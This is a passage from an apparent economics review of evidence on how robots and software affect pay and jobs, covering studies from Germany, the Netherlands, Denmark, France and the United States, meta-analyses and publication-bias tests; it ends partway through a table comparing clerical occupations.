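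Robots may have affected employers' power over pay. Byambasuren measured this power by dividing the revenue that an additional worker brings in by that worker's wage. In a perfectly competitive labour market the ratio is 1. In the average German manufacturing plant it was 1.27, so workers received about 79 cents of each euro they added. Routine workers started from a comparatively strong position, receiving 77 cents, while non-routine manual workers received 50 cents.

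In eastern districts with low union coverage, one more robot per thousand workers raised the ratio for routine workers by 0.05. For a worker who started at the average for routine workers, that would lower the share from 77 cents to about 75. Most large car plants are in western Germany, so Byambasuren attributes the effect to the threat of robots rather than their arrival. Employers who could automate the work can bargain harder, and workers in the east have fewer other employers and are reluctant to move west. In districts with high union coverage, the effect was about a tenth as large and not significant.

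Employers' power can grow without a wage cut, because the ratio of the value of a routine worker's output to pay rises if the output becomes more valuable and pay stays the same. That would reconcile this result with the absence of a clear wage loss in the same districts.

The finding is fragile, though. It was the only clear increase among Byambasuren's twelve estimates, which covered three kinds of worker in four kinds of district, and it is based on 527 yearly observations of districts. When Byambasuren added robots in other industries as a separate variable, the estimate was similar in size but no longer distinguishable from zero once the standard errors allowed for districts with similar industries.

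### Retraining, ageing and exports

In Germany, about three-quarters of the additional workers who stayed at their plants because of robots moved to a different occupation, usually one with fewer routine tasks. Dauth and colleagues found no sign that incumbent workers went back to university, so they must have learned the new work on the job or in shorter courses. Retraining is therefore a plausible reason why so few incumbents lost out. The study has no American plants to compare, so it doesn't show that American workers fared worse because their employers trained them less.

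Ageing, like a minimum wage, can bias comparisons of robots and pay. When middle-aged workers are scarce, they earn more and firms buy robots in response, so the effect of robots on pay looks better than it is. Bekhtiar and colleagues' wage estimate for manufacturing fell from −0.8% to −2.2% when they controlled for age and sex, as this bias would predict. Ageing might therefore explain some of the favourable results in comparisons of countries. It is a less convincing explanation for the German regional results, because Dauth and colleagues controlled for each county's share of workers aged 50 or over.

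The Japanese researchers, in a column for RIETI, a Japanese economic research institute, describe Japan as unusual because it adopted robots very early and makes them at home. Domestic production keeps the jobs and profits of robot makers in the country. But the industry estimates compare industries that buy robots, and employment grew more in those whose robots became cheaper, so jobs at robot factories are unlikely to explain the result. Japan's early start may matter more, because firms that automated before their foreign rivals had a cost advantage.

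Export markets could explain both the Japanese and the German results. A car maker that sells worldwide can respond to lower costs by producing far more cars, whereas one that sells mainly at home soon runs out of customers. Dauth and colleagues suggest this as a reason why robots in the car industry created so many service jobs in Germany. Their results barely changed when they controlled for German trade with China and Eastern Europe, but those controls do not account for extra sales to the rest of the world.

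If exports are the explanation, some of the losses may occur abroad. Automation in a rich country can also replace work that its firms used to buy from poorer ones, as when an American factory brings assembly back from Mexico and uses robots to do it. National studies of countries that adopt robots leave out these effects. Marius Faber tested for them in 2020 by relating employment in Mexican local labour markets to their exposure to robots installed in the United States.

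### How countries count robots

German and American robot figures both come from the IFR, but the German ones are more complete. Dauth and colleagues had to leave out less than 5% of German robots because the IFR had not assigned them to an industry. Acemoglu and Restrepo had to assign about 30% of robots to industries by assumption. Errors in those assignments would usually bias the American estimate towards zero, so the true gap between the countries would be larger than the estimated one.

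Japan's figures are harder to compare with the others because its statisticians changed which machines they classify as robots. Under a broader definition, each counted robot represents less automation, so the estimated effect of one robot is smaller, but a loss like the one found in the United States would not become a gain. A change of definition partway through the data could distort the estimates more if it affected some industries more than others. It would also distort the prices that Adachi and colleagues use, because adding cheap machines to the count lowers the average price of a robot.

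## Studies that follow individual firms and workers

Dauth and colleagues followed German workers for 20 years, but they knew only how many robots each worker's industry had installed, not whether the worker's employer had bought any. Other researchers have linked records of which firms acquired robots to records of those firms' workers and their pay. In the most detailed of these studies, which covers the Netherlands, robots appear to lower the pay of routine factory workers by 5.4%. The estimated loss shrinks to about 1% when the researchers compare each worker's own pay over time.

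### Which firms bought robots

Japan, South Korea and Germany make almost all of the world's robots, so most other countries import theirs. Customs authorities record industrial robots under a separate product code, and researchers with access to these records can see which firm imported them, when, and at what price. Tax records show what each employer paid each employee, so researchers can follow workers from one employer to the next.

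Customs records misclassify some firms because integrators import robots and resell them. The integrators are counted as robot users, and their customers as firms without robots. Humlum (2021), in *Robot Adoption and Labor Market Dynamics*, tried to remove the resellers from Danish data and checked the result against a government survey. Import records are of little use in Germany, which makes its own robots. Deng, Müller and colleagues (2023), in *Robots, Occupations, and Worker Age*, instead added questions about robots to an annual survey of nearly 16,000 German workplaces and linked the answers to social security records.

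Researchers then compare how pay or employment changed at firms that adopted robots with how it changed at firms that did not. This works only if the two groups would have changed in the same way without robots, but adopters are unusual firms. In Denmark, they were on average 2.6 times as large as other firms in 2018. In the Dutch data, their employees earned about €32 an hour, compared with €24 at other firms, partly because adopters employed fewer people with little schooling.

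### Wages at Dutch firms

In *Robots and Workers*, Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen (2025) studied Dutch firms in manufacturing, construction, transport, energy and mining from 2009 to 2020. They counted a firm as an adopter once its robot imports since 2009 exceeded €2,500, the median value in their data. That is little for a robot, but it excludes installation and programming. Other cut-offs gave similar results. Of the 46,914 firms, 218 qualified as adopters, and they employed almost 7% of the workers. Compared with similar firms, adopters increased output by about 15% and hours worked by 4%, while labour's share of their income fell by almost 5 percentage points.

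The wage estimates come from about 333,000 people who worked in these industries at some point during the period. Acemoglu and colleagues separated directly affected workers, whose tasks a robot could do, from their coworkers. They defined directly affected workers in three ways: people in blue-collar routine jobs; people whose job titles match something robots do, such as welding; and people with no more than secondary schooling. The table gives the estimated effect of an employer's robot adoption on hourly wages, with standard errors in brackets.

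| Definition of directly affected workers | Directly affected | Directly affected, worker fixed effects | Other workers | Other workers, worker fixed effects |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Blue-collar routine jobs | −5.4% (1.5) | −0.8% (0.8) | +3.4% (0.7) | +1.5% (0.5) |
| Jobs robots can do | −6.1% (1.4) | −1.4% (0.9) | +3.2% (0.7) | +1.4% (0.5) |
| No more than secondary schooling | −6.9% (1.2) | −1.3% (0.7) | +4.9% (0.7) | +1.8% (0.5) |

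Worker fixed effects give each person a separate constant, which removes lasting differences between people, so the estimates use only changes in each person's own pay. The estimates without them control for lasting differences between firms, but not for differences in who holds which job.

### Why the loss shrinks

Suppose that engineers earn €36 an hour and welders €24 at a typical firm. Another firm, with equal numbers of each, pays its welders the same but pays its engineers €42 because they are unusually good. It then buys robots, and nobody's pay changes. A regression that allows for a higher average at this firm but assumes the usual €12 gap predicts €39 for the engineers and €27 for the welders. Their actual pay after adoption is €42 and €24, so the estimated effect of robots is a €3 raise for engineers and a €3 cut for welders. With worker fixed effects, the estimates are correctly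 zero.

Acemoglu and colleagues found this pattern in the Dutch data. Among workers in jobs that robots do not directly affect, those at firms that adopted robots at some point had a lasting pay advantage of about 6.5% over similar workers elsewhere, and they had it before the robots arrived. Among routine workers, the advantage was about 1% and could be due to chance. Robot adoption did not noticeably change the kind of people firms hired or lost.

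The researchers attribute about half of the original effects to such differences between workers. For routine workers, the estimated wage loss shrinks much more, from 5.4% to 0.8%. With a standard error of 0.8, the plausible range runs from a loss of about 2.4% to a gain of 0.8%. The gap between routine workers and their colleagues is more robust. When the researchers compare people within the same firm and year, and keep worker fixed effects, adoption lowers routine workers' relative pay by 2.3%, with a standard error of 0.8. The Dutch data are therefore stronger evidence that routine workers fell behind their colleagues than that their real pay fell.

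The main estimates could understate the loss because the researchers know a person's occupation only from labour force surveys, sometimes ten years old, and so misclassify some people. When they used only occupations recorded within a year, the estimated losses were somewhat larger, at 3% to 6%, but too imprecise to differ statistically from the main estimates. They also could not check closely whether routine workers' pay was already lagging before adoption. Average pay showed no unusual trend until the year before the robots arrived, but separate estimates for routine workers were too noisy to be useful.

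In estimates with worker fixed effects, hours also fell, by 2.7% for routine workers and 1.5% for their colleagues. Total hours at these firms still rose because they include the hours of new employees, while the worker estimates cover people who already had a job. Annual income, which combines pay, hours and time out of work, fell by about 1.5% for directly affected workers and rose by about 1.5% for the others. Strict rules on dismissal may have limited the job losses.

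### How adopters take business from rivals

If a robot lets one furniture maker cut its prices, it will take some customers from its competitors. It might hire ten people while a competitor lays off ten. Comparing the two firms would show a gap of twenty jobs in favour of the one with the robot, although the industry has gained none.

Acemoglu, Lelarge and Restrepo (2020), in *Competing with Robots*, measured this effect in France. Of 55,390 firms, 598 adopted robots between 2010 and 2015, but they employed 20% of manufacturing workers. Adopters became more productive and employed more people, though production workers made up a smaller share of their staff. Their competitors shrank by more than the adopters grew. MIT News reports that adopters' total hours rose by 10.9%, while a 20-percentage-point rise in robot use reduced an industry's employment by 3.2%. If adopters employed a fifth of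 an industry's workers, those figures would imply employment at the other firms fell by almost 7%.

Spanish manufacturers show a similar pattern. Koch and co-authors used an annual survey that asked firms whether they used robots, and found that adoption raised output by 20% to 25% and lowered labour cost per unit, as cited in Humlum's 2019 version of the Danish study. Deng and colleagues report that employment of both high-skilled and low-skilled workers rose at the adopting firms, but Koch and co-authors also found losses at firms whose competitors adopted robots.

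These results explain how robots can raise employment at the firms that buy them and lower it in the surrounding industry. The size of the firms' own gains is less certain, because expanding firms are more likely to invest. Bonfiglioli and co-authors, who also used French import records, found mostly insignificant changes in employment after adoption. When they tried to isolate adoption unrelated to a firm's own prospects, they estimated that employment fell 43% and value added per worker rose 230%. Deng and colleagues point out that these estimates are implausibly large and rest on a weak predictor of adoption. *Firm-Level Automation* (Bessen, Goos and colleagues, 2020) found that automating firms in the Netherlands grew faster than others, but that their employment growth slowed markedly around the time they automated.

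Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen also looked at wages in Dutch firms without robots whose competitors had them. They measured competition as the share of an industry's sales, excluding the firm's own, that went to robot adopters. To separate the effect of robots from other changes in the industry, they predicted this share from earlier robot adoption in South Korea and Taiwan, which do not compete directly with Dutch firms. A one-standard-deviation increase in competitors' adoption cut a firm's hours by 6% and its value added by 4.4%.

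Hourly pay in these firms rose by about 3% for people outside routine blue-collar work when adopters' share of sales rose by 11 percentage points. The researchers suggest that adopters were hiring more of these people, so other firms had to pay more to keep them. Routine workers' pay fell by about 4% relative to their colleagues'. It is unclear whether their pay fell in absolute terms. The estimate is a loss of about 1% without worker fixed effects and a gain of about 2% with them, and either could be due to chance.

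### Denmark with and without robots

Humlum used the Danish data from 1995 to 2015 to estimate how robots affected the whole economy, including firms that had none. He first matched 454 firms that adopted robots with others in the same industry that had similar sales and a similar share of wages going to production-line staff over the previous three years. Relative to the matched firms, the adopters' sales then rose by 20% and their total spending on wages rose by 8%. Spending on production workers fell by about 20%, while spending on "tech workers" (engineers, researchers and skilled technicians) rose by about 30%. These wage totals combine pay and the number of jobs, so they don't show how hourly wages changed.

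To estimate wages, Humlum built a model of firms and workers. Each year, firms decide whether robots would earn back their cost, and workers choose an occupation and whether to work in manufacturing or services. Switching occupations is difficult, especially for older people, and workers who switch lose the value of skills specific to the old job. Wages adjust until employers want as many workers in each occupation as are available. Humlum fitted the model to Danish data, then ran it again with robots so expensive that no firm would buy them. The difference between the two runs is the estimated effect of robots.

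By this measure, robots raised average real wages in Denmark by 0.8%. Production workers in manufacturing earned 5.4% less than they would have without robots, and tech workers in manufacturing earned 3.3% more. The remaining groups gained between 0.4% and 1.3%. Manufacturing production workers make up about 3% of Danish employment, so their loss reduces the average by less than 0.2 percentage points.

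The Dutch study also contains a figure of 5.4%, but it measures something different and the match is a coincidence. The Dutch estimates compare firms with and without robots, so, like comparisons of towns, they miss any fall in welders' pay that occurs at both kinds of firm, whereas Humlum's model includes it. A 1% loss for individual Dutch workers and a 5.4% loss for a Danish occupation can therefore both be correct.

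The Danish figure depends on the model's assumptions, however. Humlum calculates that if workers could not switch occupations, robots would lower production workers' wages by about 40%, roughly eight times the estimated loss. A modest error in estimating how hard it is to switch could therefore change the result considerably. In the 2019 version, which used the same sources, the estimated loss was 6%, the gain for tech workers was 2.3%, and the loss without switching was only five times larger. The model also leaves out unemployment, because it assumes that wages adjust until everyone has work.

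The Danish manufacturers with the most to gain from robots adopted them first, so consumers had already received more than half of the total benefit from lower prices when only about 30% of manufacturers had adopted robots. Further adoption therefore may not bring proportionally larger gains.

### Studies that find no harm to low-skilled workers

Aghion and co-authors found that when French manufacturers invested in modern equipment, employment rose, even among unskilled production workers. Hirvonen, Stenhammar and Tuhkuri found that Finnish firms' investment in advanced equipment did not hurt low-skilled workers. Acemoglu, Koster and Ozgen cite both results as exceptions to the pattern of losses for production workers.

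Both studies measure much more than robots. The French study infers automation from equipment investment, which includes machines that don't replace workers as well as those that do. The Finnish study covers many kinds of advanced production equipment. In the task model, replacing an old machine with a better one raises wages, so the average wage effect of all these purchases can be positive even if replacing welders with robots lowers wages.

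But the breadth of the measure is also an advantage, because factories buy far more equipment than robots. For judging how modern machinery as a whole has affected production workers, these two studies deserve more weight than the Dutch one, with its 218 adopters. The Finnish researchers also found that firms used new machinery to make new products. These products bring in new sales, and firms need people to make them.

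Aghion and co-authors find that adopters take less business from domestic rivals in industries that face international competition. This fits the suggestion that export markets explain the favourable German and Japanese results.

Norwegian and Canadian studies tracked robot imports. In Norway, Barth and co-authors found that robots widened pay differences within manufacturing firms, benefiting managers and college graduates. In Canada, Dixon and co-authors found that firms that adopted robots employed more people overall but fewer managers, and that staff turnover rose. Total employment at a firm can therefore rise while people who worked there before the robots lose out.

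### What happens to people who leave

Bessen, Goos and colleagues (2025), in *What Happens to Workers at Firms that Automate?*, followed Dutch employees when their firm made an unusually large investment in automation. They estimate that the average worker lost 9% of one year's earnings over the next five years, mainly because they worked fewer days. Losses were larger for older workers, people with mid-level education, and employees of small firms. Firms' investments in computers caused no such losses.

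The 2020 draft by Bessen and colleagues, which estimated the loss at 10%, describes the study design in more detail. The study uses Dutch firms' reported spending on outside automation specialists, which covers self-service checkouts, warehouse systems and automated customer service as well as factory machinery, in every private industry except finance. The researchers counted an automation event when this spending reached at least three times its usual share of a firm's costs, which happened at 29% of 35,567 firms between 2000 and 2016. They compared people who had worked at these firms for at least three years with people on similar pay in the same industry whose employers automated at a different time. Every firm in the comparison automated at some point, which reduces the risk of mistaking the traits of automating firms for the effects of automation.

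Affected workers earned about 1% less than the others in the year of the event and 3% less by the fifth year, losing a total of about €4,000 each over the five years. In the fifth year, 12.5% of affected workers left their employer, compared with 8.8% of the others. Unemployment and other benefits replaced about 15% of the lost earnings, and early retirement became more common. People who had joined the firm within the previous three years did not lose income, perhaps because they had fewer skills tied to the old way of working, or because the firm had hired them with the new system in mind.

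The draft found no clear fall in daily pay for people who still had work, and attributed most of the loss to time without a job. But affected workers spent about 13 more days out of work over the five years, which is about 4% of a calendar year or 5% of a working year. That accounts for at most half of a 10% loss. Falls in daily pay too small for the study to distinguish from zero could account for much of the rest.

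The average loss also covers everyone who was at the firm when it automated, including managers and people whose tasks did not change. If the loss fell mainly on those who left, they lost far more than €4,000 each on average. Bessen and colleagues did not know workers' occupations, so they could not test whether routine workers fared worst.

### Younger and older workers

Deng and colleagues found that German manufacturing plants took on more young workers when they bought their first robots. The researchers compared 116 plants that adopted robots between 2015 and 2018 with plants that never did. Employment rose by about 5% in the year of adoption. The number of workers aged 20 to 35 rose by 11%, and by 13% a year later. The number of older workers didn't change significantly, but more of them left.

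Deng and colleagues checked whether robots took over more of the tasks done by older workers than by younger ones. Using a German survey of tasks at work, they found that the share of routine tasks in manufacturing jobs varied greatly by occupation but hardly at all by age. They conclude that robots displaced workers of all ages alike, and that younger workers moved more easily into the new tasks that robots created. Employers also have more reason to train people who will stay for decades, although the researchers found no change in how much training the plants offered.

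Employment of engineers, technicians and managers rose. The number of people in simple manual jobs, which have the highest share of routine tasks, stayed the same, but both hiring and departures increased. Plants were apparently replacing some manual workers with others, so the stable headcount does not show that existing workers kept their jobs. The study has no wage data and follows plants for only one year after adoption. Some of the growth in young staff began before the robots arrived, and the researchers acknowledge that a surge in orders could have led plants both to hire people and to buy robots.

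In Humlum's model, older production workers lose the most from robots because younger ones can move into tech and other occupations where pay is rising. The Dutch robot study also found larger losses among women and among people aged 55 or over.

American evidence points instead to people in mid-career. Petrova, Schubert and colleagues (2026), in *Robotization and occupational mobility*, estimated how robots affected what workers could expect to earn over the rest of their careers. They used 18 million résumés from American job boards to calculate how often people moved from each occupation to every other, and combined these rates with local wages. The resulting measure, which they call "career value", is higher for a job that often leads to a better-paid one than for an equally paid job that rarely does.

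Petrova and colleagues found that one more robot per thousand workers lowered career value in an area by about 1.5%, or $3,360. Two-thirds of the loss came from lower wages and one-third from a smaller chance of moving up. The wage part, about 1%, is close to Acemoglu and Restrepo's 0.77%. Both studies compare areas in much the same way, so Petrova and colleagues' result may also depend heavily on car-making towns.

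People with 6 to 20 years of experience lost the most. Petrova and colleagues suggest that newcomers can still change direction, while people with long careers have skills and contacts that make them hard to replace. The difference from the European findings may also reflect what each study measures. A 58-year-old assembler's career value falls little because few promotions are left to lose, but the same worker would struggle to find another job if the plant no longer needed assemblers.

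Fewer chances of promotion can reduce lifetime earnings even for people whose wages never fall. Between 2000 and 2016, rising real wages added about $16,100 to the average American career value, while worsening career paths reduced it by $12,500. Robots explain only part of that deterioration, and Petrova and colleagues do not claim they explain all of it.

### Workers who were never hired

All the firm studies follow people or firms through an event, which makes some losses hard to detect. The Dutch robot study includes only people who held an industrial job at some point after 2009, and its employment estimates track those who already had one. It also drops people from the employment measure after their first year of unemployment, so its estimates barely capture long spells without work. Bessen and colleagues restrict their main results to employees with at least three years at the firm.

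Dauth and colleagues found that German factories adjusted to robots largely by hiring fewer young people. This need not reduce any existing employee's pay, so a study that compares workers' pay with their own earlier pay would find no loss. Deng and colleagues found that plants that adopted robots hired more young people, but the two findings are compatible. Deng and colleagues also found that young employment fell at plants without robots, and they suggest that those plants account for the decline in areas with many robots.

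If someone would have become a welder in 2005 but took a warehouse job instead, the records contain no factory wage to compare with the warehouse wage. Comparisons between areas can capture the lost wages if the person still lives in the area, but they cannot identify who lost them.

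## What the pooled estimates show

Researchers who compare areas, industries, firms and individual careers reach different answers about robots and pay, partly because each comparison measures something different. A meta-analysis treats the estimates from many studies as observations, so researchers can average them and look for the reasons they differ. Three teams have done this for robots and wages, and all find an average effect close to zero, but they disagree about which workers, if any, lose.

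### Putting estimates on one scale

Studies measure robots in different units. Some estimate the percentage change in pay for each extra robot per thousand workers, while others estimate the change when an industry moves up a ranking, or the gap between firms with and without robots. Averaging these figures directly would make no sense. Guarascio, Piccirillo and Reljic (2024), in *Will robot replace workers?*, and Schneider (2025), in *Do robots boost productivity?*, therefore convert each estimate into a partial correlation coefficient. This number, between −1 and 1, measures how closely two things move together after allowing for the study's control variables. The formula is

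r = t/√(t² + df)

Here t is the estimate divided by its standard error, and df (degrees of freedom) is roughly the number of observations minus the number of variables in the regression. The standard error of r is √((1 − r²)/df).

Suppose two studies both find that one more robot per thousand workers lowers pay by 0.5%, with a standard error of 0.25, giving a t-statistic of −2. One study compares regions and has 396 degrees of freedom, so its correlation (r) is −0.10. The other follows individual workers and has 39,996, so its correlation is −0.01. Schneider's rule of thumb treats a correlation below 0.07 as negligible, one up to 0.17 as small and one up to 0.33 as moderate. By that rule, the first study found a small effect and the second a negligible one, although both found the same loss of pay. A correlation near zero means that robots account for little of the variation in pay, but the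 loss per robot can still be substantial.

Schneider weights each estimate by the inverse of its standard error, so more precise estimates count more. In the example, the weighted average would be much closer to −0.01 than to −0.10. Schneider also reduces the weight of studies that report many estimates, because a single study could otherwise dominate the average. In the productivity data, one of the 85 studies supplies 549 of the 1,849 estimates, while half supply six or fewer.

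### Testing for publication bias

Publication bias arises when results of one sign, or statistically significant results, are likelier to appear in print. To test for it, researchers relate each estimate to its standard error:

r = b₀ + b₁ × (standard error of r) + chance error

If researchers published every result, imprecise studies would miss the true effect by a wide margin, but equally often in either direction, and b₁ would be about zero. If instead the true effect were zero and researchers published only significantly negative results (those about two or more standard errors below zero), a study with a standard error of 0.05 would appear only if its estimate was −0.10 or lower, and one with a standard error of 0.005 only if its estimate was −0.01 or lower. Published estimates would fall by at least two points for each one-point increase in the standard error, so b₁ would be −2 or steeper,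 which economists call severe selection. The other term, b₀, is the effect the equation predicts for a perfectly precise study, and it serves as the average corrected for bias.

The slope b₁ may reflect differences between studies rather than selection, for example if the imprecise studies compare countries and the precise ones compare workers. Researchers therefore add features of each study to the equation, such as the country, period, kind of worker and statistical method. This meta-regression also shows which features go with higher or lower estimates.

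### Three averages near zero

The largest collections of wage estimates are in *Robots and wages* (Jurkat, Klump and Schneider, 2025) and *Do Robots Decrease Humans' Wages?* (Logchies, Coupé and Reed, 2024). *Robots vs. Workers* (Guarascio and colleagues, final version 2025) has far fewer, because Guarascio and colleagues searched for studies of employment published between 2010 and 2022 and added wage estimates only where those studies reported them.

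| Meta-analysis | Wage estimates | Average effect | Publication bias | What goes with higher or lower estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Jurkat and colleagues | 2,468 from 55 papers | Close to zero, not significant | Little overall, but towards negative results in US studies | Countries, control variables, level of aggregation, functional form |
| Logchies and colleagues | 2,586 from 52 studies | No clear evidence of a sizeable effect | Inconsistent results | Definition of the wage, level of aggregation |
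| Guarascio and colleagues | 195 from 19 studies | Negligible | Towards negative results | Country, sector, skill, type of contract and others |

In the master's thesis behind the second of these, Logchies (2024) adds that most estimates are not statistically significant and the significant ones are too weak to count even as small effects. In Guarascio and colleagues' data, the simple average correlation is −0.03, which shrinks to between −0.004 and −0.006 when they keep only the most precise estimates.

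These are not three independent confirmations. The teams searched the same literature at about the same time, so their collections must overlap heavily.

### Do researchers favour negative results?

Guarascio and colleagues ran the test for publication bias in six ways.

| Method | Slope on standard error (b₁) | Slope significant? | Corrected average (b₀) |
|---|---|---|---|
| All estimates count equally | −1.96 | Yes | +0.044 |
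| Precise estimates count more | −0.63 | No | −0.004 |
| Each study counts equally | −0.04 | No | +0.002 |
| Comparing one study with another | +0.94 | No | −0.034 |
| Comparing estimates within a study | −3.14 | Yes | +0.086 |
| Predicting standard errors from sample size | −2.29 | Yes | +0.056 |

They conclude that researchers report negative wage effects too often. The table supports this less firmly than they suggest, since three of the six slopes could be due to chance, including the two from methods that limit the influence of imprecise estimates or of studies with many estimates. Their result for the average effect is better supported, since only one corrected figure exceeds the 0.07 that Schneider requires for a small effect, and it is positive.

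Jurkat and colleagues locate the publication bias more narrowly, in studies of the United States. Part of the gap between American and European findings may therefore come from which American results were published. Acemoglu and Restrepo's 0.77% could still be right, because the test assesses the estimates as a group, not individually. The bias could have entered after their study. Guarascio and colleagues observe that researchers often copy the models and methods of the most influential studies, and they give *Robots and Jobs* as an example. An economist who reran that design and found no loss might have assumed a mistake and dropped the result.

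The two teams also differ on whether American wages fared worse. *Robots vs. Workers* lists the United States among the places with adverse outcomes. In the 2024 regression, American wage estimates were 0.37 lower than those for other developed countries, but estimates for the European Union were lower by almost as much, 0.35. The regression also assumes that publication bias is equally strong everywhere. If it was stronger in American studies, as Jurkat and colleagues find, some of that bias would look like a worse effect on American wages.

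### Disagreement over worker groups

Guarascio and colleagues find that wage estimates are 0.10 lower in manufacturing and 0.23 lower for middle-skilled workers. The gap for middle-skilled workers would be a moderate effect by Schneider's rule of thumb, and it fits the theory that machines replace routine work, much of which is middle-skilled. Estimates for low-skilled workers were also lower, but the difference was not significant when more precise estimates got more weight. Jurkat and colleagues find no economically significant effect for any subsample of workers, group of countries or level of aggregation.

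The larger study deserves more weight here because Guarascio and colleagues' wage regression includes 17 features of studies and estimates but draws on only 19 studies. The result for a feature such as "middle-skilled" can therefore easily reflect something else about the two or three papers that report it. When Guarascio and colleagues compare estimates within the same study, which removes that problem, the gap for middle-skilled workers shrinks from 0.23 to 0.04.

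### How a loss can vanish in an average

Neither result establishes what happened to the wages of routine-task specialists. Suppose a region has 1,000 equally paid workers, 250 of them specialists. Robots lower the specialists' pay by 6% and raise everyone else's by 2%. Half of all the workers have a college degree, but only 50 of the specialists do.

| Group | Workers | Specialists among them | Average change in pay |
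|---|---|---|---|
| Routine-task specialists | 250 | 250 | −6.0% |
| Everyone else | 750 | 0 | +2.0% |
| No college degree | 500 | 200 | −1.2% |
| College degree | 500 | 50 | +1.2% |
| All workers | 1,000 | 250 | 0.0% |

An economist who studies the region's average wage will correctly report no effect. A meta-analysis of twenty such studies from similar regions will also give an estimate of zero, with a very small standard error. More studies of this kind would make the estimate more precise but would not reveal the 6% loss.

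The gap between specialists and other workers is 8 percentage points, but splitting workers by education reveals only part of it. The gap between workers without and with degrees is 2.4 points, because each education group includes both specialists and others. A 2.4-point gap could be hard to distinguish from chance in ordinary data.

Real estimates could cancel out in the same way. Before adding worker fixed effects, Acemoglu et al. found a 5.4% wage loss for blue-collar routine workers in the Netherlands and a 3.4% gain for other workers. These would cancel out in a workforce where 39% of people hold blue-collar routine jobs.

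### What the zero rules out

The pooled average is good evidence against a large, general fall in pay. If robots had lowered most workers' wages in most places by several per cent, thousands of estimates should not centre on zero, despite differences in method. Predictions of such a fall were common. Coupe (2025), in *Is AI really coming for our jobs and wages?*, compares current warnings about AI with those of more than a decade ago that robots were taking people's jobs.

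The pooled average could include losses for routine-task specialists, as long as other workers gained. It could also mean that robots changed nobody's pay, or that losses in one country offset gains in another. Most of the studies that Guarascio and colleagues pooled focus on workers as a whole, so the average alone doesn't show which of these happened.

The thousands of estimates are not all independent, because most studies use the IFR's robot counts. In Schneider's productivity data, about 85% of the estimates and about six in ten of the studies use IFR figures. If the IFR's count for an industry is wrong, every study that uses it shares the error, and pooling the studies will not remove it. The choice of data also affects the results, since Guarascio and colleagues find that wage estimates based on IFR data are 0.13 lower than the rest.

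Jurkat and colleagues' finding on subsamples, more than the average estimate does, makes large losses for routine workers in every country unlikely. If specialists had lost 6% everywhere, estimates for less educated workers or production workers should at least lean towards losses, and with 2,468 estimates a consistent lean would probably show.

Smaller or more local losses remain possible, because few studies of robots and wages identify routine workers directly. Guarascio and colleagues recorded whether an estimate covered routine or non-routine workers. Employment estimates for non-routine workers were about 0.12 higher than others, as the displacement effect would predict. Their wage regression, which kept only statistically significant features, has no term for routine work. With 195 estimates, that could mean that routine workers' wages did not differ or that too few studies had measured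 them.

The pooled estimates also leave out much of the best evidence on routine-task specialists. Guarascio and colleagues excluded studies that don't separate robots from other automation, such as Acemoglu and Restrepo's comparison of 500 American worker groups, and their search ended before the Dutch robot study appeared. Both exclusions are reasonable in a meta-analysis of robots.

### Small gains in productivity

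Schneider's meta-analysis of productivity covers the other side of the theory, the savings that could pay for higher wages. It draws on 1,849 estimates from 85 studies of labour productivity and total factor productivity, including measures that count pollution as a cost. The estimates are positive and significant in 57% of cases and negative and significant in 3%.

Much of this apparent effect comes from selective publication. The simple average correlation is 0.093, but it falls to 0.010 when more precise estimates get more weight. Test statistics bunch just above 1.96, the usual threshold for significance. Schneider estimates that a significantly negative result is about one-twentieth as likely to be published as a significantly positive one, and that a positive but insignificant result is about one-sixth as likely. After correction, most methods leave an effect of 0.01 or less, and none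 reaches 0.07, the threshold for a small effect. Schneider works for VDMA, the German machinery makers' association, whose members would presumably prefer a finding of larger gains.

Correlations again don't show the size of the effect in ordinary units, but 31 of the studies estimate how much productivity rises for each 1% increase in robots. The corrected average is 0.0031%. At that rate, doubling the number of robots raises productivity by about 0.2%, and the fourfold increase between 1993 and 2007 would have raised it by about 0.4%. By contrast, Graetz and Michaels calculated that labour productivity would have been 5.1% lower without robots. The pooled figure may be too low for industries that started with almost no robots, because a move from one robot to two counts the same as a move from 1,000 to 2,000.

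In the task model, "so-so" robots would produce a tiny productivity gain and an average wage effect near zero, along with losses for routine specialists. But the productivity and average wage results would be the same if robots mostly replaced older machines, a possibility Schneider also raises, and few specialists would then have lost tasks.

Schneider's comparisons give little sign so far that productivity gains from robots grow over time, though larger gains could still come, since firms need years to reorganize production and train staff around a new technology. Productivity estimates centred on years after 2007 are lower than earlier ones, and estimates for manufacturing, where most robots are used, are lower than those that also cover other sectors. Schneider reads this as diminishing returns, because firms automated the easiest tasks first and each further task is harder to automate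 and saves less. If so, robots installed since 2008 have done less than earlier ones to offset the losses of the workers they replaced.

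## How AI differs from robots and earlier software

AI is software, so the closest precedent for its effect on pay may be the programs that took over office bookkeeping, filing and typing from the 1980s onwards. Acemoglu and Restrepo estimated software's effect on wages in both of their main studies of the United States, and the results seem to conflict.

### Two estimates for software

In *Robots and Jobs*, Acemoglu and Restrepo found that robots reduced wages and employment in commuting zones. They found no such negative effect from information technology (IT), meaning computers and software, or from capital investment as a whole. In their 2022 study of 500 worker groups, they predicted each group's task displacement from one technology at a time and estimated similar relative wage losses from specialized software and from robots.

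These findings are compatible because the area study relates wages to how much an area's industries invest in IT, while the group study relates them to the tasks a group lost. Much IT investment takes no tasks away from workers, as when an architect's office buys faster computers, and in the task model such purchases raise pay. The group study uses software only to predict task loss, so it measures how much wages fall per lost task. That can be the same for two technologies even if one automates far more tasks per dollar.

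Suppose a group's relative pay falls by 1.6% for each 1% of its tasks that machines take over, whatever the machine. If $1,000 per worker spent on robots automates 1% of tasks, and the same amount spent on IT automates 0.1%, relative pay falls by 1.6% with robots and 0.16% with IT. Even a small pay gain from more useful computers would hide the loss from IT.

Comparing areas is also a poor way to measure how office software affects wages. Robots are concentrated in car-making towns, but every town has offices, so comparing towns would miss a fall in clerks' pay that happened everywhere.

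The software-only estimate may include some of the effect of dedicated machinery and robots, because some industries adopted all three during the same years and the data cover only 49 industries. Still, Dutch evidence from Bessen and colleagues also suggests that software lowers pay when it takes over tasks. Workers lost earnings when their firm invested heavily in automation, but not when it invested in computers, and a lot of computer spending does not automate tasks.

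### Two kinds of clerk

Pay in an occupation does not always fall when software takes over its routine tasks. *Expertise* (Autor and Thompson, 2025) compares American accounting clerks with stock and inventory clerks. Both groups did a lot of routine work in 1980, and computers later took over much of it.

| Occupation | | 1980 | 2018 | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accounting clerks | Workers | 1.62 million | 1.11 million | −32% |
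| | Average real hourly pay | $13.07 | $18.17 | +39% |
| Inventory clerks | Workers | 0.54 million | 1.48 million | +175% |
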